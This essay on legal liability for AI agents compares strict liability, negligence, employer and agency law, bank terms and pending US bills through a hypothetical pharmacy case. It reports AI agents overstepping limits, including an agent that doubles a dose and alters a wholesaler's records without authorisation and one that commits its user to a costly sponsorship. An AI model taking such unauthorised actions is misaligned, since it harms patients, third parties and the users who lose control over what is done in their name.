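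Defenders of this view can point to medicines, which also harm some patients unpredictably. A painkiller that causes stomach bleeding in a few people isn't automatically defective, but a batch with twice the stated dose is. Courts have applied this distinction for decades without making drug companies pay for every side effect. The analogy is imperfect because regulators assess the known risks of medicines before approving them, while many AI agents reach the market without a comparable official judgment of how many errors are acceptable.

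The better reply is that the two rules can produce different results even when a court weighs the same costs and benefits. Suppose the laboratory's model has a flaw that makes it confuse two similar dose formats, and the software firm had no reasonable way to find it. The firm was careful, so it wins a negligence case. Under the directive, however, it is liable for a defective component it built into its product, and the patient doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake. The firm also can't argue that the risk was undiscoverable if a well-equipped research group could have found the flaw. The directive's rules on evidence also make some cases easier to prove.

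The objection is stronger for difficult judgments. If the safest scan-reading system that anyone can build misses one tumour in fifty, a court is unlikely to call it defective for missing one. The patient would then bear the loss, as in a negligence case where everyone had been careful.

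## The view that developers should pay even when they were careful

Strict liability in its purest form would also compensate the patient with the missed tumour, because the patient wouldn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) links growing support for this rule to recent incidents with rogue agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm third parties.

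### The rule for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), a company digging a canal in New York blasted rock on its own land, and the stones damaged a neighbour's house. The court made the company pay without proof that it had been careless. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, explains that tunnels and mines need dynamite, but debris may land somewhere unexpected even if everyone is careful.

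The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but almost everyone drives, so a careful driver isn't strictly liable. Fairness is another argument for this distinction, since drivers expose one another to much the same risk, while a quarry's neighbours are exposed to flying stones without sharing in the profit.

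Porcaro thinks advanced AI could qualify, because models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and their safeguards will never be perfect. Porcaro's main example is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The condition about common use could be hard to apply, because only a few companies train the most powerful models but many people use them. A court's answer might depend on whether it treats training or use as the activity.

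The pharmacy case doesn't fit the rule well. A dose limit or a pharmacist's check would probably have prevented the overdose, so a court could decide that reasonable care is enough to control the risk. A US appeals court reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The railway wanted the manufacturer that shipped the chemical to pay for the clean-up, whether or not it had been careless. Judge Richard Posner refused, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. He added that the rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, not substances. The laboratory could likewise argue that supplying a model isn't dangerous, even if letting it dispense medicines unsupervised is. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss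 or stolen data, which is a further problem for the wholesaler.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Usefulness can't be a complete answer, since courts impose strict liability for blasting even when it is done to build a useful tunnel. But under an older version of the Restatement, which many courts still follow, judges weigh an activity's value to the community, so Calo is probably right about most of those courts. English courts would be even less willing to impose strict liability. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a case about an explosion in a munitions factory, the House of Lords declined to create a general rule of strict liability for dangerous activities.

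Calo's objection is to relying on judges, not to strict liability itself. A legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous, and most current proposals are for legislation.

### How carefully a company acts, and how much it does

The economic argument for strict liability starts from a gap in negligence law, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under Learned Hand's formula, courts ask whether a company left out a worthwhile precaution, but not whether the activity was worth doing at all. For example, a court can judge how carefully someone drove, but it doesn't normally ask whether the trip was worth the risk. A careful driver who drives twice as far causes about twice as many accidents and still owes nothing. If drivers had to pay for every accident they caused, they would have a reason to drive less, as well as to drive more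 carefully.

Suppose that deploying an agent earns a company 70,000 euros and carries a 10% chance of causing 1 million euros of harm, so the expected harm is 100,000 euros. A precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by 50,000 euros. The table compares the company's options, excluding any damages, when the precaution costs 40,000 euros and when it costs 60,000.

| Option | Company earns (euros) | Expected harm (euros) | Net result (euros) |
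|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy without the precaution | 70,000 | 100,000 | −30,000 |
| Deploy with a precaution costing 40,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | −20,000 |
| Deploy with a precaution costing 60,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | −40,000 |

If the precaution costs 40,000 euros, negligence law requires it, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. The company takes the precaution and is left with 30,000 euros, while the expected harm to victims is 50,000 euros. The deployment therefore does more harm than good, even though the company has met its legal duty.

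If the precaution costs 60,000 euros, negligence law doesn't require it. The company goes ahead without it and keeps 70,000 euros, while the victims bear an expected 100,000, a net social loss of 30,000. Strict liability would stop the deployment whether the precaution was the cheaper or the more expensive one, because a company that has to pay for the harm would lose money with or without the precaution. But a deployment that earned 150,000 euros would still go ahead, because with the cheaper precaution the company could pay an expected 50,000 euros in damages and make a profit of 60,000.

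Under negligence law, a court could find that deploying the agent at all was careless, just as it could find that nobody should let an agent dispense medicines without a check. But the court would need to know how much the deployment was worth and how risky it was, and the company usually has the best information about both. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the company. It also rewards precautions that no outsider knows about. If an engineer at the laboratory thinks of a 20,000-euro fix that would prevent 50,000 euros of expected harm, a claimant may never learn that the fix was possible, but a strictly liable laboratory has a reason to adopt it.

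The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims "can't prove what they can't see". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues criticise many laboratories in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) for revealing too little about their safety measures and testing.

Shavell also identified a drawback of strict liability: people who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure. This hardly matters for the wholesaler, which didn't choose to deal with the agent. It matters more for someone who gives a personal agent access to every account they own. Contributory negligence can reduce that person's award if they were careless, but not if they were careful and used the agent far more than its benefits justified.

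### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for American states to adopt. The bill would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model (one of the most powerful general-purpose models) is an abnormally dangerous activity.

The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as additions, and that control a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need almost four months for a run of that size. The harm must also be catastrophic, which means at least one of the following:

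- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The developer would have to pay for harm above these thresholds even if it had been careful, and it couldn't use as a defense that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Integrators, deployers, users and cloud companies would be exempt unless they belonged to the same group as the developer, but victims could still sue them under other laws. The bill would also cancel any contract that made one of these companies cover the developer's liability. This would protect firms in the "squeezed middle", but only from the cost of catastrophes.

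The pharmacy case falls far below the thresholds, with one patient in hospital and total losses of 330,000 euros. Neither the patient nor the wholesaler would normally get anything from the laboratory under this bill.

However, the thresholds for deaths and injuries also cover the cumulative harm that one developer's models cause over twelve months, so they don't require a single disaster. If a laboratory's models had 500 million users and seriously injured one user in a million each year, they would reach the threshold of 500 injuries. The pharmacy patient could then argue that the laboratory owed the full 80,000 euros, although the claim would have failed if the total had been 499. The laboratory would reply that an overdose in a pharmacy isn't part of a catastrophe, and the patient would have to find out how many other people had been hurt and prove that the models were responsible. But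 if courts applied the definition as written, the bill could cover some fairly ordinary mistakes.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill for smaller harms, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and set out factors for deciding whether one is defective, so the patient would again have to prove a defect. An earlier proposal by the institute (2024) would presume that the developer of a general-purpose system just below the most advanced level had been negligent unless it could prove otherwise. That would help a patient who couldn't find out what had happened inside the laboratory, but a developer that could prove it had been careful would still owe nothing.

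### The CLAIM Act and Gabriel Weil's proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a rule that would help more people in the wholesaler's position. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

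The CLAIM Act fits the pharmacy case better than the model bill because it focuses on what agents do to other people. If the laboratory counted as the agent's developer and altered business records counted as harm, the wholesaler could recover its 50,000 euros. The patient, who has no contract with the laboratory either, could recover 80,000. The two claims total 130,000 of the 330,000 euros. The chain chose to buy the agent, so its contract with the software firm would probably still govern its own loss of 200,000.

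Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a more limited bill. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is closer to negligence, since a developer that had set reasonable limits wouldn't have to pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed a broader theory of how liability could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Stanciuc reports that Weil is concerned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In a 2024 essay, Weil argued for strict liability at least where harm comes from the "inherently dangerous nature of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior". By this reasoning, the wholesaler has a better argument than the patient, because an agent that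 rewrites a stranger's records to fix a shortage is unpredictable and uncontrolled, whereas ordinary software could also misread a dose.

Weil also proposes a wider use of punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss. American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would extend them to cases where a small accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

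Suppose a laboratory's system has a 1% chance each year of causing a 10-million-euro accident, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a 1-trillion-euro disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is 10 million euros a year. But if the laboratory is worth only 50 billion, its own expected cost from the disaster is at most 500,000 euros a year, and the other 9.5 million doesn't affect its decisions. A court could correct this by adding 950 million euros in punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident. Since that accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would add the missing 9.5 million to the laboratory's expected yearly costs before any disaster happened.

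The main difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of the disaster. If it were one in a million, the same calculation would give 95 million euros instead of 950 million, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing either figure. The pharmacy case would probably lead to a small punitive award or none, because a doubled dose reveals almost nothing about the risk of a global disaster. The unauthorised changes to the wholesaler's records might reveal a little.

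A recommendation from the Institute for Law & AI avoids much of this guesswork by naming the harms it covers. It would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it would not cover the pharmacy's victims.

### Altman and the Illinois shield

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them, according to Revell (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*.

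OpenAI has backed a liability framework consistent with this view. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* is a bill that would limit lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, explains that it would protect a developer that had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic backed a competing bill, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

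The Illinois bill and the Future of Life Institute's cover disasters of about the same size. If a model killed 100 people, the institute's bill would make even a careful developer pay, while the Illinois bill would protect even a careless one, as long as it hadn't been reckless. Companies might publish better safety reports to qualify for this protection, but they would also have less reason to be careful. Victims of smaller accidents, such as the pharmacy patient, could still sue a careless laboratory under ordinary law, so the laboratory might owe 80,000 euros for carelessly injuring one patient and nothing for carelessly killing 100 people.

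### Useful products and open models

Critics of strict liability worry that it would keep useful products off the market. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in the outcome, warns against hampering innovation and stifling competition. In a Lawfare essay, Weil accepts that this is the most serious objection but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. A system that creates more value than harm should still be profitable. On this reasoning, if Altman is right that the benefits of AI far outweigh the risks, AI companies as a whole should be able to afford the damages.

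But this assumes companies can collect most of the value they create. Suppose the agent in the table also gets medicines to patients sooner, and this is worth 60,000 euros to the patients but the company can't charge for it. The total benefit is then 130,000 euros and the expected harm is 100,000, so the deployment is worthwhile even without the precaution. Under strict liability the company still won't go ahead, because it would earn 70,000 and expect to pay 100,000. Ramakrishnan discusses these "externalized benefits" in a law review article on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like the laboratory's.

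Supporters can answer that most businesses don't collect the full value of what they sell. A bakery doesn't, but it still has to pay for flour. If a product brings large benefits that its maker can't charge for, the government could subsidise it, which seems fairer than leaving injured patients to bear the cost.

The objection is harder to answer when AI replaces people whose mistakes come under a more lenient rule. The hospital, for example, would have to compensate more patients after switching to a more accurate machine. It would bear the cost even if the developer paid the patients, because the developer would raise its price. A legislature could remove this distortion by making hospitals strictly liable for their doctors' mistakes too, but none of these proposals would do that. A high threshold avoids most of the problem, but only by leaving most injured patients without a strict liability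 claim.

Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run or change the model, and the developer may earn nothing. If a free model were worth 10 million euros a year to its users and caused 1 million in expected harm, society would clearly gain from its release, but the developer would face possible damages without receiving any of the 10 million.

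One argument for liability is that a developer can't recall weights once it has published them, or restore safeguards that somebody else has removed, so it should consider the risk before release. The Future of Life Institute's bill also wouldn't affect developers that had never exceeded its training threshold. For those it does cover, a special clause on released weights makes the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable and happens within five years. The bill doesn't make clear whether this clause replaces its general rule, which has no foreseeability requirement or time limit, so a developer deciding whether to publish couldn't be sure that its liability would end after five years.

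### Uses the developer can't see

In the pharmacy case, the laboratory may not have known that a software firm was using its model to dispense medicines, or that nobody was checking the doses. Making it pay for other companies' choices can seem unfair, and can be inefficient if those companies could have prevented the harm more cheaply. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that the White House's policy framework of March 2026 recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Bessent's later remark that creators should be liable for what they build. It also wouldn't protect the laboratory if nobody had used the model unlawfully.

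Developers have more control than this objection suggests. The laboratory could forbid unsupervised dispensing in its terms, charge more for risky uses or require its customers to install dose limits. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. But closer supervision might require the laboratory to inspect patients' data to find out how its model was being used. Kahn warns that strict liability could also push AI companies into their customers' markets. If the laboratory had to pay for dispensing errors anyway, it might prefer to sell the dispensing agent itself. This could make the agent safer, since one company would control both the model and its limits, but it could put the software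 firm out of business.

Strict liability for the developer could also make the chain less careful. The dose limit in the earlier example cut the yearly chance of an accident by four percentage points. If the laboratory compensated the patient and the wholesaler, the chain would count only its own loss of 200,000 euros, so the limit would save it 8,000 euros a year on average instead of 13,200. The chain would still buy the limit for 3,000 euros but not for 10,000, even though the total savings to all three parties would justify either price.

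The chain would have more incentive to be careful if the laboratory could recover the damages from it whenever the chain had been careless. The Future of Life Institute's bill would prevent the laboratory from securing this right by contract in cases of catastrophic harm, though victims could still sue the chain for negligence. Porcaro suggests that the law might instead hold the company hosting a model and the model's user jointly liable. The patient and the wholesaler could then claim from the chain as well, even if the chain had been careful.

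## The view that whoever uses the system should answer for it

If the laboratory had to pay for all the harm, the pharmacy chain might have too little reason to be careful. An alternative is to hold the chain responsible first. On this view, a deployer should answer for its AI system's mistakes much as it answers for its employees' mistakes, regardless of who trained the model.

The pharmacy chain decided that software should handle repeat prescriptions. It gave the agent access to patients' files and let it send out medicines without a pharmacist's check, and it keeps the wages it saves. It can also monitor the results, since patients who receive the wrong tablets complain to the pharmacy. The laboratory that built the agent made none of these choices and may not know about them. Suing the chain is also easier for the patient, who knows which pharmacy supplied the tablets but has probably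 never heard of the laboratory.

Shavell's argument about how much of an activity a company undertakes also supports this view. If the pharmacy chain has to pay for every dispensing mistake, it has a reason to give the agent only the simplest repeat prescriptions and leave the rest to pharmacists. An AI laboratory can influence that decision only indirectly, through its prices and terms.

### The employer analogy

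In a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior compared an AI system to an employee. Lior argued that whoever the system works for should answer for its mistakes under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), the American form of vicarious liability. A pharmacy chain that replaced a pharmacist with software would be liable for the harm from a doubled dose, just as it was when the pharmacist made the mistake.

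Courts also have long experience with employees who disobey. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had to pay even though it had given its drivers printed instructions not to do this, because the driver was doing the company's business, only badly. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't escape liability by showing that it had told its AI agent not to delete anything.

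The main difficulty with Lior's analogy is that software owes no duties, so it can't commit a wrong, which is why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI. A court or legislature that adopted the analogy would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a machine. It could ask whether a pharmacist who did the same thing would have been careless. That test works for a doubled dose, but it's less clear what standard to apply to work that no human does, such as adjusting thousands of stock orders every minute. The test would also leave some victims without compensation, since the pharmacy chain wouldn't pay for a mistake that a careful pharmacist could have made.

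An employee can also lose a job, a licence or savings. Software has none of these, so any incentive to be careful has to act on the people who choose and supervise it. The difference matters less for compensation, because victims usually collect from the employer anyway.

It also isn't obvious who the employer is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) lists the difficulty of determining the principal, the person an agent acts for, among the known problems with AI agents. The pharmacy agent works for the chain, but the software firm configures it and the laboratory can change its model. Lior's own comment to Axios that laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility suggests that the employer won't always be the deployer. English courts have sometimes held two companies jointly liable for a worker both controlled, and a similar rule could cover the chain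 and the software firm.

### Agency law and the limits of authority

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. The buyer's acts bind the shop if they fall within the buyer's authority. That authority can be actual, based on what the shop told the buyer to do, or apparent, based on what the shop led suppliers to believe. If the shop secretly forbids its buyer to spend more than 1,000 euros but has always paid for larger orders, a supplier can probably hold the shop to an order for 5,000.

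Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects American courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the AI agent's conduct. Authorisation can be hard to establish. A human buyer's job title and trade customs partly indicate what the buyer may do, but an AI agent has only an instruction, which may be one vague sentence, and technical permissions, which don't settle what anyone authorised. Mark McCreary, a partner at the law firm Fox Rothschild, told GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, that traditional principal-agent law doesn't fit AI agents neatly.

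When human agents exceed their authority, the other party can often sue them personally for claiming powers they didn't have. An AI agent has no assets, so the loss has to fall on the deployer, the other party or a supplier.

The *Restatement of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary, avoids these problems by treating computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool. This usually binds users to contracts made through the program. But negligence and product liability law still apply to injuries to strangers, because the owner of a faulty tool doesn't automatically pay for the harm it causes.

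### When an agent makes a bad contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, applies in every American state except New York. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A deployer therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that nobody approved it.

The act offers less help with mistakes. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if that agent gave no chance to correct the error. For example, a customer who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page can get out of the order by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods unused. But this right covers only the individual's own errors. If the customer's AI agent orders 11 by mistake, the customer has to rely on the ordinary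 law of mistake, which generally requires that the error be serious and that either the seller had reason to know of it or the result would be too unfair to enforce. An order for 10,000 boxes from a shop that normally buys 100 might qualify, but an order for the wrong charger at the normal price almost certainly wouldn't.

Most shoppers can return a charger that an AI agent bought by mistake. Cases involving flights, shares or promises to pay are more difficult. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had a good argument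 that permission to seek meetings isn't permission to buy a sponsorship. The organisers could have answered that he had sent the agent to negotiate for him, and that they had no way of knowing its limits.

Banks have started to assign this liability to their customers in advance. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives warned that customers could be liable if an AI agent using their login details took an unwanted action (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that the bank changed its terms two weeks later. The new terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details, and a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway accepts all the risks and losses, including those from unintended actions.

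Other banks have similar terms. Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, and The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that this applies even if the agent misreads its instructions or exceeds its limits. Customers must also withdraw the agent's access in time and keep proof that they did. Colliander quotes a consultant who wonders what happens if a customer has that proof but the agent keeps acting. At Citi, customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent.

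These terms apply only as far as the law allows. Under the American rule Regulation E, a customer who reports a stolen bank card within two business days normally loses no more than $50. But this limit doesn't cover transfers made by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer has already told the bank that the permission has ended. A customer might therefore lose $50 if a thief takes $5,000, but could lose the full amount if an invited agent sends it to the wrong person. Colliander reported in November that no court or regulator had yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether the banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

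The banks have a point, because many of these customers handed over their passwords against the rules, and a bank can't easily tell whether a person or a program is typing. But the banks also stand to gain, because they are building their own agents, and Citi's new terms don't cover Citi's agents. An outside agent that keeps moving savings to the highest interest rate would also cost banks cheap deposits. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, thinks AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents too.

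The trading app Robinhood also makes its customers bear "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. But it keeps the agent's money in a separate account, with spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. Someone who puts $500 in that account knows roughly how much a mistake could cost, so it is much fairer to leave the loss with them.

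### What the AI AGENT Act leaves open

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would give people a right to send an AI agent to large online platforms in their place. In March, a federal court barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts because the account holders' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. Competition Policy International reported in June that the case was on appeal. If the ruling survives, the bill would change the current legal position.

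Under the draft AI AGENT Act, companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission in exchange for access, and accept duties that users couldn't sign away. A summary from Senator Mark Warner's office calls for agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which roughly means putting the user's interests first, as a trustee must. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists duties to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and take as much care as an ordinarily prudent person would. Software owes no duties itself, and the draft would partly solve that problem by, in effect, placing them on the provider.

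But the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid access does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform and the agent's provider could each argue that somebody else should pay. The bill was pending in a Senate committee in the summer and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

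### Dividing liability by who controlled the plan

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would make liability depend on who controlled the plan that led to the harm, rather than choosing between the deployer and the developer in advance. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people act together when their plans interlock and each responds to what the other does. Yao doesn't think AI systems really share plans with anyone, but believes that users often behave as if the systems did. A court should therefore search the log for the point where the agent left the task the user had authorised.

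If a person controls every step, as with a calculator, Yao would keep the ordinary rules on products and warnings. The table shows the cases where the AI system plays a larger part.

| Who controlled what | Yao's example | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| The user set the goal and the agent chose the means | The Davos sponsorship | Whoever built or supplied the agent without suitable limits, with a share for a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority |
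| The AI system gave advice and a person acted on it | Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | The person, if the system had warned them to check; possibly the developer, if it had hidden the uncertainty |
| The agent adopted a goal that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot steers a vulnerable user towards self-harm | The developer, under strict product liability |
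| Control changed during the task | A coding agent publishes a personal attack on someone who rejected its code | The operator or the supplier, depending on the freedom the operator gave it and the safeguards it had |

The Davos result comes from the law on independent contractors. A homeowner who hires a builder to put up a wall normally isn't liable for the builder's careless methods, because the homeowner chose only the result. Heyneman likewise chose only the goal, and the agent chose to buy a sponsorship. A human builder would have to pay for the damage, but software can't, so Yao moves the liability to the company that let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

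Yao applies the old distinction between a detour and a "frolic" to the chatbot. A delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route is still working, but one who drives off to visit a friend in another town is on a frolic, and the employer isn't liable. An agent is on a frolic only if no chain of steps in the log connects the harmful act to the user's goal. The Davos agent wasn't on a frolic, because the sponsorship was a way, though a bad one, of getting its user into the event.

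Yao also says a reasonable developer should build in confirmation before high-risk actions, honest signs of uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. This is useful because a judge can check whether a confirmation step existed without understanding the model. But Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirming everything, and in Yan's experiment people approved almost half of the excessive actions that the software flagged.

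A bigger problem is that the contractor rule could reward vagueness. A manager who just tells the agent to sort out the shortage has a better chance of escaping liability than one who writes detailed instructions and so controls the means. Yao's exception for users who *knowingly* give blanket authority doesn't fully solve this, since many people are vague without thinking about it. Courts could borrow another exception from contractor law, under which someone who carelessly hires an incompetent builder can be liable for the damage.

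### The case for shielding developers

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025 by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would go further in protecting developers. It covers AI that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in serving their clients. A developer would be immune from civil claims over the AI's errors if it published a description of the model, its known weaknesses and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and kept these up to date. Reckless or deliberate misconduct would end the immunity. These professionals would keep their existing duties to check what they rely on. Like the AI AGENT Act, the bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

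There is a good argument for this arrangement. American law already treats many medicines similarly. A manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has usually met its duty to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and the manufacturer doesn't. The lawyers in *Mata* could have discovered the invented decisions by looking them up, and the court fined them $5,000 after they continued to defend the citations. Developers who feared every malpractice claim might also forbid medical use of their models, which would be a loss if those models diagnose better than doctors. The bill would also make developers publish information that many now keep to themselves.

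The argument is weaker when the professional can't realistically catch the error. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and a published list of the system's weaknesses probably wouldn't have helped them much. If a court found that a doctor had relied on the system reasonably, the doctor wouldn't be liable for negligence and the developer would be immune. The patient would then bear the whole loss, even if the developer had built the model carelessly.

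### Small deployers and standard contracts

Deployers often object that they can't inspect the model. They usually can't see its training data, and a thorough test is expensive. If a test costs 20,000 euros and each of 1,000 small pharmacies has to run it, they will spend 20 million euros looking for flaws that the laboratory could look for once. A pharmacy that found a flaw couldn't repair the model and could only add a limit or stop using the agent.

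In principle, contracts could still pass liability to the right company. A pharmacy that expects to pay for mistakes can demand a warranty from its supplier, which can demand one from the laboratory. Large customers can bargain this way. JPMorgan Chase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), a letter to suppliers, requires them to ensure that their AI systems meet key legal requirements, including some that may affect the systems' design. A single pharmacy that sent such a letter to an AI laboratory would probably get no reply. Like the bank's own customers, it has little room to negotiate and has to accept standard terms, which may cap the supplier's liability at a small part of the possible loss.

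Contracts between a vendor and a business don't bind the people their system harms, so a victim can try to sue both. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the vendor in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday answered that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

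In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims against Workday to go ahead on the theory that the company was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly let Workday decide whom to reject, a traditional part of hiring, and federal discrimination law can cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. The judge's theory treated the company as the agent, although Competition Policy International describes the agent as Workday's screening tool. Because a company can owe duties and pay damages, the judge's theory avoids most of the difficulties with treating software as an agent.

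In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. The theory also depends partly on the wording of discrimination law, so it wouldn't automatically help someone harmed by an overdose. But under it, a court can hold a vendor answerable for a task its customers gave it without excusing the customers.

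### The pharmacy case

Under the employer analogy, the chain owes the patient 80,000 euros even if its managers chose, tested and supervised the agent carefully. A pharmacist who doubled a dose without a reason would have been careless, and the agent was doing the chain's ordinary work.

The wholesaler's position is less certain. *Limpus* helps it, because the agent changed the records to solve the chain's own problem. But if a human employee had changed them through carelessness, the wholesaler might still have only a pure economic loss and no claim. It would have a stronger claim against the chain if an employee had broken in deliberately. To use that comparison, the wholesaler would have to persuade a court that software can act deliberately, or that the difference shouldn't matter. If it succeeded, the chain would owe another 50,000 euros.

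The chain would then face the full 330,000 euros, including its own loss of 200,000. If its contract capped the software firm's total liability to it at 40,000 euros, it would be left with 290,000. A national chain could survive that, but an independent pharmacy with a yearly profit of 60,000 euros would lose almost five years' profit because of an error in a model it had no way to examine.

Yao's approach would shift much of this liability to the software firm, which built an agent that could take irreversible steps affecting other people without asking. If a court put 70% of the blame on the firm and 30% on the chain, the firm would pay 56,000 euros of the patient's claim and the chain 24,000. The chain's share would rise if it had knowingly switched off a confirmation step. If the law allowed the wholesaler's claim, that loss would be divided in the same way, because changing the records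 was an unauthorised means of fixing the shortage and not a new goal.

The RISE Act might protect the laboratory if a pharmacist had used the agent's output to fill the prescription. But no pharmacist looked at this prescription, so it would be odd to say that a professional used the agent as a tool.

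## The view that regulators and criminal law should act as well

Supporters of public enforcement want victims to get damages, but they also want someone to prevent the harm or stop it early, because money sometimes comes too late to help. In the pharmacy case, the patient is in hospital before anyone can sue. Even if Gene Lokken's family wins its case against UnitedHealthcare, Lokken will still have missed the rehabilitation. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may lose their home before a court orders the agency to pay.

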